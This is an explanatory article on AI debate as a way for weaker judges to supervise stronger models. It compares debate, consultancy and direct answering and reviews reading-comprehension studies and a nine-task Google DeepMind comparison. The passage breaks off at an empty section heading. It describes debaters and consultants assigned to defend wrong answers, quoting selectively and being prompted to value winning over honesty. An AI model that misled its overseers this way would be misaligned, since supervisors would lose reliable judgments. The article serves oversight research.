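# AI debate when the judge has the same information as the debaters

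## How debate experiments work and what their judges can see

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisor. Two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward, in the hope that models trained to win debates will learn to tell the truth because it is the best way to win.

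Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that raters who cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one will train the model merely to sound truthful. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Checking the result takes human judgement, and even an expert would find it very hard to judge the full output directly. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.

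Debate adds a second, equally able model and rewards it for exposing the first one's errors. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, but testing it is difficult because nobody can score a judge's verdict on a question that has no known answer. Experimenters therefore use questions with known answers and a judge who is worse at them than the debaters. Experiments differ a good deal in why the judge is worse, and what a good result means depends on that reason.

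### One question under three protocols

Suppose the question is whether 8,051 is prime, meaning that its only divisors are 1 and itself. The judge must choose between "prime" and "not prime". The right answer is "not prime", because 8,051 = 83 × 97.

In direct answering, the judge gets the question and the two answers, with no help from another model. A judge in a hurry might try 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, find that none of them divides 8,051, and answer "prime".

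Michael and colleagues devised consultancy as a comparison for debate. It adds one AI, the consultant, which argues for an answer the experimenter assigns at random. The judge may question the consultant before deciding. If the consultant is assigned "8,051 is not prime", it can give the factors 83 and 97, and the judge can multiply them to check. If it is assigned "8,051 is prime", it can truthfully point out that the number is odd, that its digits add up to 14 (so 3 does not divide it), and that dividing it by 5, 7, 11 or 13 leaves a remainder. The judge could ask about larger divisors, but the consultant has no reason to mention 83 and 97, and there is no opposing debater to do so.

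In a debate, two debaters argue their cases to the same judge. If the question is whether 8051 is prime, one debater might list numbers that don't divide it, and the other might answer that it equals 83 × 97, which the judge can check by multiplying. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), debates run for three rounds, with the debaters writing either simultaneously or in turn. In the original proposal, each debater picks its own answer, and the two may agree. Most experiments instead assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other, then measure the judge's accuracy, which is the share of verdicts that match the known answer.

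Some experiments instead use a proposer, who writes out a solution, and a critic, who assesses or attacks it. In the prime-number case, the proposer might submit "prime" with its working, and the critic might reply with the two factors. The natural comparison is an answer-only baseline, in which the judge reads the problem and the proposed solution, then marks the solution right or wrong without hearing further argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses this kind of baseline for code and grid puzzles, where the judge can see the whole task.

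### Three advantages a debater can have over a judge

In 2018 most AI systems were weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues could not easily test debaters that reasoned better than their judge. Instead, they gave the debaters information that the judge could not see, a change they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In their experiment, two debaters saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only a few of its pixels. A classifier that could see the whole image would hardly need the debate. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns revealing six pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), an OpenAI blog post about the work, Amodei and Irving describe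 the full image as a stand-in for information beyond human scale.

Later experiments used a text instead of the picture. Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a science-fiction story but showed the judge only their arguments and short quotations. This kind of advantage, which the experimenter creates by giving debaters a text and hiding it from the judge, is a withheld-source gap. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of test with language models as debaters and found that debate helped judges who had not read the story. They list as a limitation that the strong and weak parties in their experiment differ only in access to information.

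There may also be a knowledge gap, where the debaters know facts that the judge does not, though nobody has hidden a text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had non-experts judge debates on little-known subjects such as mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Irving and colleagues explain debate with a more everyday example, in which two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had never heard of expedited passports would be learning about them from a debater with a stake in the verdict.

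A reasoning gap is the advantage debaters have when they reason better than the judge from the same material. The prime-number question is a fairly pure case, because the number itself contains everything needed to answer it, and the judge can see the number too.

Debaters may still have more knowledge than the judge when a paper describes its questions as "closed-book" or says that they involve no information asymmetry. Kenton and colleagues call a task "closed" when judge and debaters see the same question and answers and there is no article to consult. This removes the withheld source but not the knowledge gap, because a large model that has learned how the body breaks down a certain drug can still supply that fact to a small model that has not. If debate helps on such a question, it may again do so by giving the judge information, this time from the debater's memory. Mathematics, code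 and logic puzzles come closer to isolating reasoning, since the problem statement usually contains what the solver needs. Even there, knowledge and skill can be hard to separate. A solver who remembers the right algebraic identity will factor 8,051 in seconds, and one could call that either. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) creates another kind of advantage by giving a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge, which in effect widens the reasoning gap.

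The gaps also differ in what a judge can do about a lie. When the judge cannot see the source text, the experimenter can supply a tool that confirms whether a quotation occurs in it. Khan and colleagues did this, and they warn that without it the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story. Irving and colleagues make the same point by noting that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin shows heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it. Facts in a model's memory are harder to handle because there is no passage to quote, and Khan and colleagues mention that a debater cannot easily cite such "parametric knowledge." When the gap is in reasoning, the judge can, at least in principle, redo the disputed step.

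Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that hiding information from the judge is a poor proxy for a difference in capability between judge and debaters. A person may spot a contradiction in a subject they know but miss one in a subject they don't, and an elaborate enough lie can mislead even a judge who knows the subject. Debate's success with one kind of gap between judge and debaters is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

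### Measuring the gain over the judge alone

Direct answering has two versions in experiments that withhold a text from the debate judge. In one, the judge sees the question without the text. In the other, the full-source baseline, the judge reads the whole text before answering. Khan and colleagues call these the naive and the expert judge. The naive judge's accuracy indicates how well a judge can do with guesswork and prior knowledge alone, and the expert judge's accuracy is a reasonable ceiling for what debate might achieve.

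The two baselines give a way to express how much of the withheld information's value a debate restores:

share of the gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − accuracy without the source) ÷ (accuracy with the source − accuracy without the source)

The formula has the same form as the "performance gap recovered", a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper on weak models supervising strong ones. Suppose a judge scores 50% without the text, 70% after a debate and 90% with the text. The debate added 20 of a possible 40 points, so the share recovered is 50%. A debate that left the judge at 50% would recover nothing, and one that misled the judge into scoring 40% would give a share of −25%. The share can exceed 100% if the debaters help the judge more than reading the text would.

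Debate can produce a recovery of 50% without helping the judge reason. The debaters may only have passed on, through their quotations, half of what the judge was missing, and the same judge would have scored 20 points higher by reading the text. To test whether debate helps the judge reason, the experimenter has to provide both the text and the debate, then compare the judge's accuracy with the 90% it reaches with the text alone.

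If the experimenter withholds nothing, judges "with the source" and "without the source" have the same material, so the two baselines are equal. If both are 70%, the share recovered is undefined, because the formula divides by 70 − 70. The numerator can still be calculated. It is now the judge's accuracy with debate minus the judge's accuracy when answering directly, and debate helps only if this difference is positive. A debate that brings the judge to 70%, which recovered half the gap in the earlier example, adds nothing here because the judge would have reached 70% alone.

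Researchers sometimes also report "performance gap recovered" when the judge can see everything. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of 45% for mathematics problems that the judge reads in full. This figure is based on the accuracy of the model that solves the problems, and the ceiling is the accuracy that model reaches when it trains on verified answers. The measure is reasonable, but it does not involve a withheld text and should not be compared with the percentages from reading comprehension.

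A direct-answering baseline also helps separate the effect of the debate from what judges already knew. Judges may know the answers from general education or because the test questions were in a model's training data, so an accuracy of 80% after a debate may have little to do with the debate. Carro and colleagues instead ask each judge for an answer before and after the debate, and use the judge's prior belief as the baseline.

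### How an argument can help a judge who has every fact

Debate could help even a judge who already has all the material, by pointing out something the judge has not noticed. A contest problem that asked for the factors of 8,051 shows how this could happen. Carl Pomerance, a mathematician known for methods of factoring, describes it in *A Tale of Two Sieves* (Futility Closet's *The Clever Way*, 2020, reprints the passage). He spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever method, started trying divisors one by one too late, and missed the problem. The clever method was to notice that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

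Without that trick, a solver who tries the prime numbers in order fails with 22 of them before reaching 83. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. The debater who names the factors gives the judge the result of a search that the judge had no time to carry out, without adding any evidence about the number.

Classical information theory does not account for this kind of help. Its data processing inequality implies that processing data from a source cannot add information about that source, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from being told the factors. But every real judge has limited computing power, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that computation can create information for such observers.

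In the original theory of debate, Irving and colleagues (2018) modelled a judge and debaters who face the same question with the same information, but only the judge has limited computing power. They illustrate the idea with the board game Go, in which both players and any onlooker see the whole board. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is the best one, but if two strong programs play on from that move, each trying to refute the other, the novice can count the score at the end and see who won. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes later theory, too, as mostly a study of unequal computational resources.

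Debate helps a judge who has the same information as the debaters only when arguments are much easier to check than to find, and false arguments are easy to expose. Factoring meets both conditions. A debater arguing that 8,053, a prime, is not prime would have to name two factors, and the judge could show that they were wrong by multiplying them. The judge must do that multiplication rather than side with whichever debater sounds surer. Many questions offer no such test. In a long proof, the judge may not be able to recognise a flawed step even after the honest debater points to it, so the debate adds reading without making the decision easier.

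### Why assigned-side consultancy is easy to beat

Many papers report that debate beats consultancy, but consultancy is a weak baseline. The experimenter assigns the consultant's side at random, so half the time the judge hears an unopposed case for the wrong answer. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, however much the consultant knew. If the judge accepts 90% of the correct cases and rejects half of the incorrect ones, accuracy is 70%, the average of 90% and 50%, and the same judge might well do better without a consultant.

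Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which one person faces one unreliable expert. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, which gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate. The format also resembles ordinary use of AI, since *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. But an ordinary assistant does not argue for the wrong answer half the time, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more often than that. Kenton and colleagues likewise suspect that the even split makes consultancy a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say that beating consultancy amounts to showing that a judge who hears both sides does better than one who, half the time,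 hears only the wrong side.

In *Open consultancy* (2024), Roger proposed a harder comparison, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Roger argued that if the truth is easier to argue for, a consultant trained to be convincing will end up choosing the truth, even if it would rather deceive. A reply to the post disputed the premise, pointing out that without an opponent, a model can give a non-expert equally plausible cases that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate another weakness of open consultancy as a test of supervision with the extreme example of a judge who always believes the model. In a small trial on school arithmetic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so this judge would score above 90% without supervising the model at all. Kenton and colleagues later paired open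 consultancy with an open form of debate, in which one debater chooses its side.

Another fairer baseline keeps both sides but removes their exchange. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) uses double consultancy, in which the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer, side by side, and neither consultant responds to the other. Any gain from debate over this baseline must come from refutation. In the prime-number example, that gain would be small, because the factors settle the question whether or not anyone presents them as a reply.

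When the judge has all the material, none of these comparisons can replace a comparison with the judge answering directly. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compared protocols on 100 questions by how much an AI gains from arguing for the truth instead of a falsehood. Consultancy did worse on this measure than a judge working with no help. In a hypothetical case, a judge might score 75% alone, 65% with a consultant and 70% after a debate. Debate would then beat consultancy by five points but still fall five points short of the judge working alone.

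## Reading comprehension: judges with and without the passage

Most experiments that hide a text from the judge take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts. The texts average 5,159 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). About three quarters of them are stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and most of those are science fiction. One of the easier questions is what a character called Russell fears most. The options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone (the correct answer), and living forever.

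Pang and colleagues wanted questions that people could not answer by skimming. They paid writers to read each text in full before writing questions about it, then tested the questions on two groups. One group had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a keyword, then 5 more seconds to choose an answer. The other group read the whole text with no time limit. Pang and colleagues classed a question as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, which gave 3,360 hard questions. They then asked three new readers to answer each of 367 sample questions without a time limit. The majority vote matched the official answer on 93.5% of the sample questions and on 89.1% of the hard ones.

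The hard questions suit a debate experiment because a careful reader can find the answer and a hurried one usually can't. They are a weaker test of reasoning about a whole story. The unhurried readers thought a hard question needed a third or more of the text only 26% of the time. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for language models that read long texts, reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most QuALITY questions. If a few paragraphs settle a question, a debater who quotes them gives the judge most of what is needed to answer it.

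The debate studies cut the four options to two, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

### Judges who could open the passage

In the earliest of these studies, the judge could open the story. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had a 500-character limit and came with one to three snippets of up to 250 characters each from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The two writers on a question did not reply to each other, so the format is closer to double consultancy than to debate.

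The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a timer, which opened the entire story for 90 seconds. When it ran out, they had another 30 seconds to decide. Workers rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with the snippets, and the story with both the snippets and the arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the story.

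Parrish and colleagues break down accuracy by how they selected the wrong answer option for each question. Some were options that most hurried readers had chosen, some were options that most readers of the full passage had considered the best distractor, and about half were both.

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
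| Hurried readers and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in every group. Adding the arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points. The null result in the paper's title therefore concerns the arguments. Accuracy with both snippets and arguments was still 1 to 5 points higher than with the passage alone, because of the snippets.

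A follow-up survey gives some idea of why the arguments helped so little. Of the 91 workers who replied, nearly a quarter said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignore them. Workers who used the arguments were no more accurate than those who didn't. Judges also favoured longer arguments. Ten extra words in an argument made them about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported, although arguments for right answers were no longer than those for wrong ones.

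Parrish and colleagues thought judges might need to see rebuttals. For a second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), they hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They tried out 32 freelance judges and kept the best 16. These judges answered each question twice, once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. They had up to five minutes for each answer, could read the passage throughout, and could abstain. For comparison, the judges also answered questions with the passage and snippets but no arguments.

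With a mild incentive to abstain, judges without arguments were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%, while judges with the opening arguments were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. With counter-arguments, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% without any arguments. When Parrish and colleagues raised the reward for abstaining, judges were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the evidence that arguments hurt judges' performance is weak, but there is no sign that they helped.

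Bad writing does not seem to be the explanation. Members of the research team reread a sample and rated both sides' arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. They also found that at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the argument they attacked.

Judges had 90 seconds with the full passage in the single-turn study and five minutes per judgment, or ten minutes per question, in the two-turn study, although Michael and colleagues later described both as allowing 90 seconds. The stories ran to about 5,000 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would get through about 375 words in 90 seconds and 1,250 in five minutes. Judges in both studies could look up anything in the story but could not read it from start to finish, so neither study has a true full-source baseline.

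### Judges who could not

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story at all. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could tell them from paraphrase. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, with a small score penalty for each extra round. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average.

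In 91% of debates, the judges began by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right. They ended with the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies. By then the debaters had quoted only 3.5% of the story, a little under 1,000 characters.

Khan and colleagues used language models (mainly GPT-4-Turbo) as debaters, and both people and models as judges. Debates ran for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words for the whole transcript. Their quote-checking tool ignored punctuation and capital letters but otherwise required an exact match. The judge saw each quotation labelled as verified or unverified and was told to trust only the verified ones. Verified quotations can still mislead, and the other debater has to point out when they do. For example, a debater might quote a character's promise but leave out the page on which the character breaks it.

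The table sets out the accuracies from both studies, with the share of the gap recovered calculated from them by the formula given earlier.

| Judges and debaters | No passage | Consultancy | Debate | Full passage | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging people | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) | 56% | 80% |
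| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) | 71% | 66% |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (borrowed) | 62% | 97% |
| Khan and colleagues: models judging GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 13% | 63% |

Only the bottom row has a measured full-source baseline. When Khan and colleagues gave the model judge the whole story, it scored 92.5%, about 17 points higher than with a debate. They report that, on a larger set of 400 questions, debate recovered 60% of the gap, close to the 63% in the table.

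The figures for people are less reliable. Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct, instead of having judges read the story and answer. They counted each "arguable" as half and arrived at 92.5%, which matches the model judge's score only by coincidence. Khan and colleagues took their 89% from Pang and colleagues, for whom it was the accuracy of a majority vote of three readers choosing among four options. Khan and colleagues treat this figure as a minimum, since single readers could well do better when choosing between two options on questions that Khan and colleagues had screened more strictly for clear answers. If the true ceiling were 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap instead of 97%. The 60% for people without the passage also comes from a different batch of questions. It is safer to say that debate closed most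 of the gap for human judges than that it closed all of it.

Debate did not beat reading the text in either study, and the researchers did not expect it to. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic. Radhakrishnan aimed to beat a judge without the passage, but not particularly to beat one who had it. Kenton and colleagues later found the same ordering when they extended the comparison to other texts.

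### What explains the difference

Arguments added nothing for judges who could open the story, while debate raised the accuracy of judges who couldn't by 28 to 34 points. These results aren't enough to conclude that debate works by delivering evidence, because much besides access to the passage changed between 2022 and 2024, including the baseline. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who had arguments with judges who already had the passage and the best snippets. The later studies compared debate with a no-passage baseline or with consultancy. If Michael and colleagues had used judges who had read the whole passage as their baseline, they would have reported a loss of 8.5 points. The two sets of results are compatible, though a reader who looks only at the titles could easily think otherwise.

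The debaters changed too, from freelance writers to competitive debaters and then to language models. Their skill cannot account for much of the gain over having no passage, because judges also did well when Michael and colleagues used GPT-4, which debated poorly. It repeated quotations it had already used, and judges rated it well below the human debaters at answering an opponent. Judges of its debates were still right 78% of the time, 28 points above guessing. Skill seems to matter more for whether debate beats consultancy. Debate beat consultancy with human debaters but not with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges could tell when it was wrong in consultancy as well.

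The number of turns is another possible explanation, since Michael and colleagues let debates go on until the judge was satisfied. They suggest that a debater who may always face another round has more reason not to lie. Yet hidden-passage debates seem to help even without rebuttals. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, and the judge scored 73.1%, compared with 67.2% for a judge with only the question and answers. After both the debater and the judge were trained, the gap widened to 77.7% against 67.0%. Khan and colleagues got their best results from model judges after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates. A long, open-ended debate might still help a judge who has the passage, but nobody in these studies tested this.

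Michael and colleagues also point to the judge's freedom to ask questions. Khan and colleagues tested this with human judges and found no difference in accuracy between debates where the judge could intervene and debates where the judge could only read the transcript.

Time limits probably mattered less than one would expect. In the single-turn study, judges had 90 seconds for both the story and the arguments, whereas judges in the hidden-passage studies could spend as long as they liked on the arguments. But the median worker who had the arguments finished in 57 seconds, and in a pilot, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy. Motivation is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The Mechanical Turk workers earned 15 cents a question plus 40 cents for a correct answer. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour and ranked them on a leaderboard, and many of them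 were drawn to debating. These judges may have read the arguments more carefully.

The earlier studies and the hidden-passage studies differ less in quote checking than they seem to, because judges in both knew which quotations were real. In the earlier studies, the writers selected snippets by highlighting the story itself, so every snippet was genuine, and the judge could click on it to read the surrounding lines. Judges in the hidden-passage studies could not see those lines, so if anything, the earlier judges could check quotations better.

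The comparison between studies leaves some doubt, but comparisons within single studies are stronger evidence for delivery. Khan and colleagues ran hidden-passage debates in which the debaters could submit only quotations, only arguments, or both. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, which they attribute to prose giving the debater on the wrong side more room to persuade. Parrish and colleagues had found the same order with human judges who had access to the passage and did best with snippets alone. In Khan and colleagues' survey of their human judges, 13 of the 16 who answered said they relied mostly on quotations.

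The judges' mistakes also fit this account. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quotation (the two categories overlap). Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debates their judges got wrong.

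In the delivery account, which text reaches the judge matters more than how much. Consultants in Michael and colleagues' study quoted more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges were 10 points less accurate. A consultant defending a wrong answer will quote plenty of the story but leave out the paragraph that refutes it, whereas an opponent who has read the story can supply that paragraph. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judges had failed to extract the key evidence.

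Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent is useful even when silent, because a claim without a supporting quotation is more believable if a well-informed opponent cannot refute it. This is an advantage of debate over consultancy, but it comes from helping the judge learn what is in a story they cannot read. A judge with the story could check the claim directly.

When the passage is hidden, most of the gain from debate therefore seems to come from debaters giving the judge evidence from the passage, with the opponent making sure that the right evidence arrives. None of these four studies tested whether debate also helps a judge who has read the whole story. The judges in the two studies by Parrish and colleagues lacked the time to read everything, and the later studies never gave one judge both the full text and the debate. QuALITY would also leave little room for improvement. A model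 judge with the full text already scores 92.5%, and some of the remaining errors may come from flawed questions, since debaters who had read the stories thought about one official answer in eight was wrong or arguable.

The null results are also narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Parrish and colleagues say that the single-turn study is not strong evidence against debate in general, and in the two-turn paper they suggest that debate might work better on highly technical tasks. They noticed that some of their questions had one plainly false answer, while others, such as questions about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, one somewhat better than the other. Arguments about the latter were evenly matched, and they suspect that such questions make reading comprehension an especially difficult setting for debate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*,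 Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who could attempt a task themselves did substantially better when they could chat with an unreliable assistant than when they worked unaided. The assistant was not arguing for an assigned side, so this is little evidence about debate itself, but it is evidence against the idea that help is useless unless it comes with hidden information.

### Is hiding the text a fair test?

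Kenton and colleagues object that the judge in these experiments, who cannot see the story, is "artificially" limited. They want experiments in which the judge trails the debaters in the ways a person supervising a superhuman AI probably will, such as in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. Reading the story would make the judge as well informed as the debaters, but there is no equivalent remedy for a judge who cannot follow a proof.

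Researchers who hid the text mostly accept part of this. Radhakrishnan thought that differences in capability were likely to be more relevant to the situation people will eventually face, but chose hidden passages partly because they were more likely to work with 2023 models. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls the judge who cannot see the story a proxy setting, adopted because repeatable tests are hard to design. In his 2023 slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman asks for a harder benchmark on which careful, well-resourced judges would still need the debaters. QuALITY doesn't meet this requirement, because a careful judge can read the story in an hour.

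Khan and colleagues give further practical reasons for hiding the text. The judge has to rely on the debaters instead of working out the answer alone. Experimenters can also use their best model as the judge, whereas a test based on a gap in ability requires a weaker judge, which may be too poor at weighing arguments. A long story also contains enough ambiguous material for a model to defend a wrong answer with some conviction. On general-knowledge questions, their debaters often conceded, which makes the judge's accuracy look better than it is.

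Michael and colleagues also argue that hiding information from the judge is realistic, because it resembles the position of someone judging systems that know far more than they do. Language models have been trained on more text than any person could read, and a question might depend on more evidence than any judge has time to master. Debaters revealed little of the text, and if quoting 3.5% of a story is enough to settle most questions about it, debate might let people answer questions about much larger collections without reading them. On this view, the full-source baseline is a useful ceiling in an experiment, but it would not be available in practice as an alternative to debate.

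A recent theoretical paper, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), lends some support to the premise. Lechner and colleagues dispute the assumption, common in the theory of debate since Irving and colleagues, that an AI's advantage over people is mainly computational. According to a widely held thesis in computer science, a quantum version of the standard theoretical computer can efficiently simulate any physical computer. If so, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest search problems. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to do so, Lechner and colleagues think it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. They conclude that an AI's advantage probably lies less in computation than in having learned facts about the world that people have not.

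If they are right, an information gap is more realistic to study than Kenton and colleagues allow. But a hidden story may still be a poor model of that gap, because a debater can quote a story but not a regularity that a model has picked up from millions of proteins. Michael and colleagues themselves point out that knowledge of complex patterns, or an expert's intuition, may have no short justification, and that a system with such knowledge may not be able to explain it.

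The hidden-passage experiments fit better where a written record exists but is too long to read, such as the documents in a large lawsuit or the published research on a drug. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to records that large, where the decisive passage is harder to find and the other side has far more material to quote selectively from. Unlike the judge in these experiments, a supervisor in that position could usually open and search any document, and would only lack the time to read them all. The Mechanical Turk workers who had 90 seconds with a 5,000-word story were in roughly that situation, and they did best with the snippets and no arguments.

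## Google DeepMind's nine-task comparison

Judges who could see the source and judges who couldn't were tested in separate reading-comprehension studies, which used different people, models and rules. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two conditions within one experiment, using the same debaters and judges on nine tasks. In three tasks, only the debaters could read the article. In the other six, the judges had the same information as the debaters. The experiment took about 5 million calls to language models.

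Before Google DeepMind's comparison, there was little evidence on debate when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues had tried debate on a few tests without a hidden text and found it no better than direct answering. The judge in those trials was the same model as the debaters, so the results couldn't show whether debate helps a weaker model supervise a stronger one.

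### The tasks and the judges

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions for each task from an existing test. If a question had several options, they generally kept the right answer and one wrong answer picked at random. A random wrong answer is often less tempting than the wrong answers in the QuALITY studies, which makes the question easier for a judge working alone and limits how much debate can help.

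| Task | Questions | What only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (extractive) | Science-fiction stories | The story |
| BoolQ (extractive) | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA-extractive (extractive) | Very hard biology, chemistry and physics | An expert's explanation of the right answer |
| GPQA (closed) | The same test without the explanation | Nothing |
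| MMLU (closed) | School and college questions in many subjects | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA (closed) | Questions that invite popular falsehoods | Nothing |
| GSM8KQA (closed) | School word problems, answered with short programs | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA (closed) | Logic puzzles built from made-up statements | Nothing |
| MMMU (multimodal) | College questions that combine text and images | Nothing |

The tasks with a hidden article are called extractive because the debaters extract quotations from it. A tool checks the quotations, as in the study by Khan and colleagues.

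Kenton and colleagues had to construct the answer options for two of the closed tasks. For GSM8KQA, they had a model write 32 short programs for each word problem, ran them, and kept one that gave the right number and one that didn't. In their example, Joy can read 8 pages in 20 minutes and wants to know how many hours 120 pages will take (five). The judge sees both programs but can't run them. In PrOntoQA, the task is to decide whether a conclusion, such as that Fae is not herbivorous, follows from statements such as "Fae is a cat". The right option is a valid chain of reasoning, and the wrong option is the same chain with "is" and "is not" swapped.

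Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides in the main debates. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, Gemini 1.0 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Gemma 7B, a small Google model that anyone can download. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best judge, Gemma 7B was the worst, and the other two were about equally good. All four date from 2024 or earlier. By 2026, researchers were running debate experiments with models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results describe what much weaker judges could do.

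In each of the three rounds, both debaters had private space to think, then wrote arguments of up to 150 words at the same time. The debater wrote four versions of each turn, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive, a form of best-of-N sampling. The judge read the transcript and answered without writing out any reasoning. In consultancy, each question came up twice, and the consultant defended the right answer once and the wrong answer once.

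Consultants were told in their prompt that winning is "the primary objective, not absolute honesty", but debaters were not, so consultants may have been more willing to mislead. This is another reason to give more weight to debate's comparison with direct answering than to its comparison with consultancy.

### Results with a hidden article

On extractive tasks, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy or without the article. Gemma 7B did no better with debate than without the article. Every judge was most accurate when it read the article. The pattern that Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY therefore holds for other texts and models.

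Tasks with an article hidden from the judge can also involve some reasoning. One BoolQ debate was about whether the cystic duct, which leads from the gall bladder, is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted the same sentence from the article, which says that the cystic duct and another duct join to form the common bile duct. One argued that this makes the cystic duct part of the common bile duct and so the same structure. The other argued that the two must be distinct if one forms from the other. The quotation tool marked both quotations as unverified, so it didn't help the judge choose between them. The judge had the decisive fact but still had to work out which conclusion followed from it.

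### Results with nothing hidden

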